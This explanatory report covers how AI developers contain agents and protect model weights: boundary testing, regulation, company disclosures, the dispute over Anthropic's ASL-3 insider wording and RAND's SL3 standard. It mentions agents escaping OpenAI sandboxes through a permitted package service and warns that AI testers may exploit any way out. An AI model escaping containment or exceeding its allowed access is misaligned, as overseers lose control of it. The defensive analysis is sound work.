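In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It advises companies to use a strict allowlist where possible and to route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The guidance recommends that both humans and AI systems attack the controls before a company relies on them, and that the company verify containment again before resuming work after an incident.

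Outsiders already use models to probe AI companies' defences. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). An operator that tests only with human staff may therefore probe its own boundary less thoroughly than its attackers do.

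An AI model that tests the boundary may use any way out it finds. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems as testers only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. Operators should therefore run fixed, scripted checks on the live network and let AI agents attack a separate copy that holds dummy weights and no working credentials. The copy needs its own closed boundary, which the scripts should check before the agents start.

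A copy of the network never matches the original exactly, so when the agents find a weakness, staff have to try it carefully by hand on the live network. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so an operator should repeat the exercise several times, and again whenever a stronger model becomes available.

### What a passed test leaves open

Tests that attempt forbidden connections can miss unknown flaws in permitted services. OpenAI's sandboxes could have passed every such test on 8 July 2026, because the agents left through a permitted package service. Red-teaming that service might have found the flaws, but nobody can test for every unknown flaw.

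The 73 attempts in the example cover only the pairs in the segment table, which leaves paths such as an unrecorded maintenance modem or the supplier's support connection to a cooling system untested. A physical inspection and a capture of all traffic at the building's outside links can find some of these.

A test result applies only to the network as it was during the test, and the network can drift afterward. Staff may add an exception an hour later, or a replacement server may start with old software.

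An insider who can approve a flow can open it after the assessor leaves. Authorised access can also end up with the wrong people, and a firewall may not distinguish their traffic from legitimate traffic. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which access given to a contractor let an unauthorised group use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

A boundary that stops every red-team attempt may still be weak. If ten similar attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to attackers like the red team, and an intelligence service with years to work may do much better than a team with two weeks.

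### What the rules require and what outsiders can see

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining their practices, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. It does not prescribe a network design. California is still working out how to implement the law, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

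The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show compliance by following its voluntary Code of Practice, which is more detailed than the California law. The code calls for measures against unauthorised network access, sandboxes around models, and security testing that includes outside reviews. It doesn't require a deny-by-default rule or define a passing test result.

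OpenAI has published its response to both sets of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that the company runs its models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default". OpenAI lists red-teaming, penetration tests, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification as ways of checking its security, and promises to review the framework at least once a year. The framework contains no test results. The sandboxes that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July would also have fit the description "restricted egress by default", because their network access was restricted to installing packages.

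A certificate may show that a company manages its firewall rules carefully, but an outsider can't learn from it whether a sandbox can reach the internet through a shared service. The Foundation for American Innovation found the standards behind such certificates a poor fit for AI training, and concluded that developers who improvise their own controls have no consistent, proven basis for assurance.

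Anthropic publishes more explanation but also withholds the details that matter most here. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, has sections on weight security and on sandboxing in training and evaluations, which together take up about a page in the chapter on misaligned models. After its evaluation incidents, Anthropic said it planned an independent review with METR.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's SL3. A company at SL3 should not expect to stop skilled government hackers. A rating just below SL3 would be more worrying, because the company could not count on stopping criminals and insiders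 either. The sources are anonymous, but the rating fits Anthropic's own account of its protections.

A customer or regulator who wants better evidence can ask for the dates and raw results of the forbidden-connection tests, the list of paths the testers excluded, and the name of whoever chose the scope. A company can share these privately without publishing a map of its network.

### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

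Anthropic's cloud partners hold copies of its weights, which led to a public argument about what Anthropic had promised in the ASL-3 Security Standard of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2. Under that standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3, Anthropic committed to strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

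Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting this standard, because a team from Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get physical access to the machines that run Claude if a senior executive at that company approved it. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would attempt a theft this way within a year at only about 6%. But the policy covered corporate espionage without an exception for cloud providers, and Habryka read "insiders" as people who work for Anthropic.

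Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company had extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including cloud environments, without exception, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the scenario was outside the policy's scope because people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights count as insiders. Karnofsky thought it would be quite difficult for anyone without that authorisation to extract the weights, even if they could log in to the same machines. He admitted not knowing why the policy defined insiders by access to systems rather than to weights, and offered to push for clearer wording.

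Habryka's reading fits the text better, since the text lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers and doesn't mention treating a supplier's staff as insiders. Whether Anthropic broke its commitment still depends on whether a cloud provider's staff could extract the weights, and neither side published evidence about the controls at the partners' sites. A tenant can't fully inspect its provider's network, so Anthropic itself may have had to rely partly on the providers' assurances.

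The disputed version no longer applies, but replacing it did not settle whether the company had met it. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, and the company's policy page, last updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4 as current. That version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is organised around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, with notes on the ASL levels in an appendix. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework.

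### RAND's SL3 standard and NIST's guidance

A shared standard would give assessors something more precise to test against. RAND included SL3 benchmarks in its 2024 report and has since produced a separate SL3 standard, which it presented at NIST's July workshop. The standard's text doesn't seem to be public, so an outsider can't yet check a developer's network against it. The SL5 draft is public, but it describes a much stricter network than most operators run.

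NIST's work is at an early stage. Its *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes the workshop as part of an effort to develop the data centre standards that the AI Action Plan called for. Guo and Tomlinson present their draft as groundwork for later security guidelines on the computing environment, which would become one part of a framework for the whole data centre. They call that framework "an ongoing effort".

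IAPS recommends developing such a standard in phases, starting with current best practice. This approach would suit network testing, because an operator can run every test in the acceptance procedure with existing tools.

Somebody also has to check compliance. Another RAND report sets out four options: government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry body that certifies its members, and self-regulation with more government help. Self-regulation is closest to current practice, in which developers mostly choose their own tests and how much of the results to publish.
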